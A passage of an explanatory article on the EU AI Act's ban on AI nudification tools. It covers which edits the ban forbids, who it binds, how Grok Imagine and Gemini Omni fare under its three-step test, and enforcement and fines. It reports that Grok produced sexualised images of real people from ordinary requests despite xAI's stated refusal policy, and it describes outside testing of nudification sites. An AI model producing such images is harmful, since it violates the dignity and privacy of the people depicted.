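| Undress a woman in a real photo | Yes, unless she has explicitly consented |
| Put her in a bikini | No, if no intimate parts show |
| Make a nude of an invented adult | No, if nobody can be identified |
| Draw a cartoon nude of a politician | No, because it isn't realistic |
| Brighten an existing nude photo | No, because the edit exposes nothing more |
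| Turn that photo into a sex video | Yes, unless the person has explicitly consented |

On paper, Musk's "R-rated" standard, which allows nudity only for imaginary adults, is therefore compatible with the ban. Other laws still apply to what the ban doesn't cover. The GDPR covers an altered photo whether or not it shows intimate parts.

### Whom the ban binds

The duties differ for providers, which offer an AI system under their own name, and deployers, which use one in their work. xAI is the provider of Grok, and Google is the provider of Gemini Omni. A company that builds an image app on xAI's API and sells it under its own brand will normally be a provider too, so it needs to check the safeguards itself. A shop that only makes adverts with Grok is a deployer. It breaks the ban if it sets out to make forbidden material, but not if Grok produces some by accident.

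A person who uses AI at home to make a fake nude from a classmate's photo is probably neither a provider nor a deployer under the AI Act. The Act's definition of a deployer, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Prohibited AI Practices*, excludes personal, non-professional use. Police would have to deal with that person under national criminal law.

### How to judge Grok Imagine and Gemini Omni under the ban

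Michael McNamara, one of the two members who steered the law through the European Parliament, called it "an outright ban on AI nudification apps", according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*. That is true of apps built for nudification. For general tools the law is conditional, and the test has three steps:

1. If the system's intended purpose is to make forbidden material, the provider can't offer it.
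2. If not, ask whether such material is a foreseeable result that users can reproduce without significant technical changes. If it isn't, the system is allowed.
3. If it is, the system is allowed only with reasonable and adequate safeguards that reliably prevent the material and correct misuse.

Grok Imagine probably passes the first step. The AI Act judges a system's purpose partly by how its provider advertises it, and xAI presents the spicy setting as a tool for adult content. xAI also says Grok is meant to refuse explicit images of any real person.

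The second step goes against xAI. After January it can hardly call such images unforeseeable, and users got them by typing ordinary requests.

The outcome then depends on whether the safeguards are adequate. Under the regulation, they must match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the forbidden material, so an intention to refuse isn't enough. xAI would also struggle to argue that nothing better was possible, since rival systems refused comparable requests in Reuters' tests.

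Reuters' results don't prove that Grok breaks the ban. The reporters tested Grok about ten months before the law applied, and they counted sexualised images in general, which can include people in underwear. A regulator would need to run new tests on the app and website as well as on X, and count only what the law forbids.

Gemini Omni clearly passes the first step because Google sells it for general video work. The second step is less certain. Users can upload photos of other people without showing consent, which makes misuse foreseeable, but the ban would apply only if they also got forbidden results repeatedly. Google's AI refused Reuters' requests, though that was before Omni existed, and there is no comparable evidence against Omni. The lack of a consent step doesn't break the ban by itself, because the law requires proof of consent only from systems intended to make intimate images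 of real people.

Outsiders will find it hard to test any of these tools. Mantzarlis and a colleague tested ten sites with an AI-generated portrait to avoid undressing a real person. None rejected it because of its content, and six produced a nude for free. But the ban protects identifiable people, and the woman in the portrait didn't exist, so a site could claim that it would have blocked a photo of a real person. The two reporters suggest giving regulators a full view of how tools process uploads, or letting testers legally use photos donated for the purpose.

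### Who enforces the ban, and what happens next

National authorities and the European Commission's AI Office share enforcement of the AI Act. The AI Office handles systems built on a general-purpose AI model from the same company, which should include Grok and Gemini Omni. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a group with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum would be €700 million, compared with €600 million under the DSA and €400 million under the GDPR.

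People can complain to the authorities or go directly to court, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*. This could help people whose images Grok altered, because they wouldn't have to wait for the DSA case.

When an AI system is built into a very large platform, the regulation makes the DSA's risk assessment the starting point, so X's missing assessment of Grok could matter under both laws. But the Commission needs the company's consent to use information gathered under one law to enforce the other. If X refuses, the AI Office may have to collect its own evidence about Grok, even though other Commission staff have been investigating it since January. The authorities must also take earlier fines for the same conduct into account, so the maximum fines under the two laws wouldn't simply be added together for X and xAI.

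The Commission's first move on 2 December was to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta, under the DSA, what they were doing to keep nudification apps off their services. These requests aren't accusations, but they mean Google has to answer for other companies' tools as well as its own. The Commission announced no new step against X or xAI that day.

It also published draft guidelines on the ban, open for comment until 8 January 2027. Until the final version appears, companies offering image or video generation in the EU can't be sure which safeguards the authorities will accept. The safest course is to refuse nude and sexual edits of any uploaded photo of a person, and to keep records of tests showing that the refusals work.
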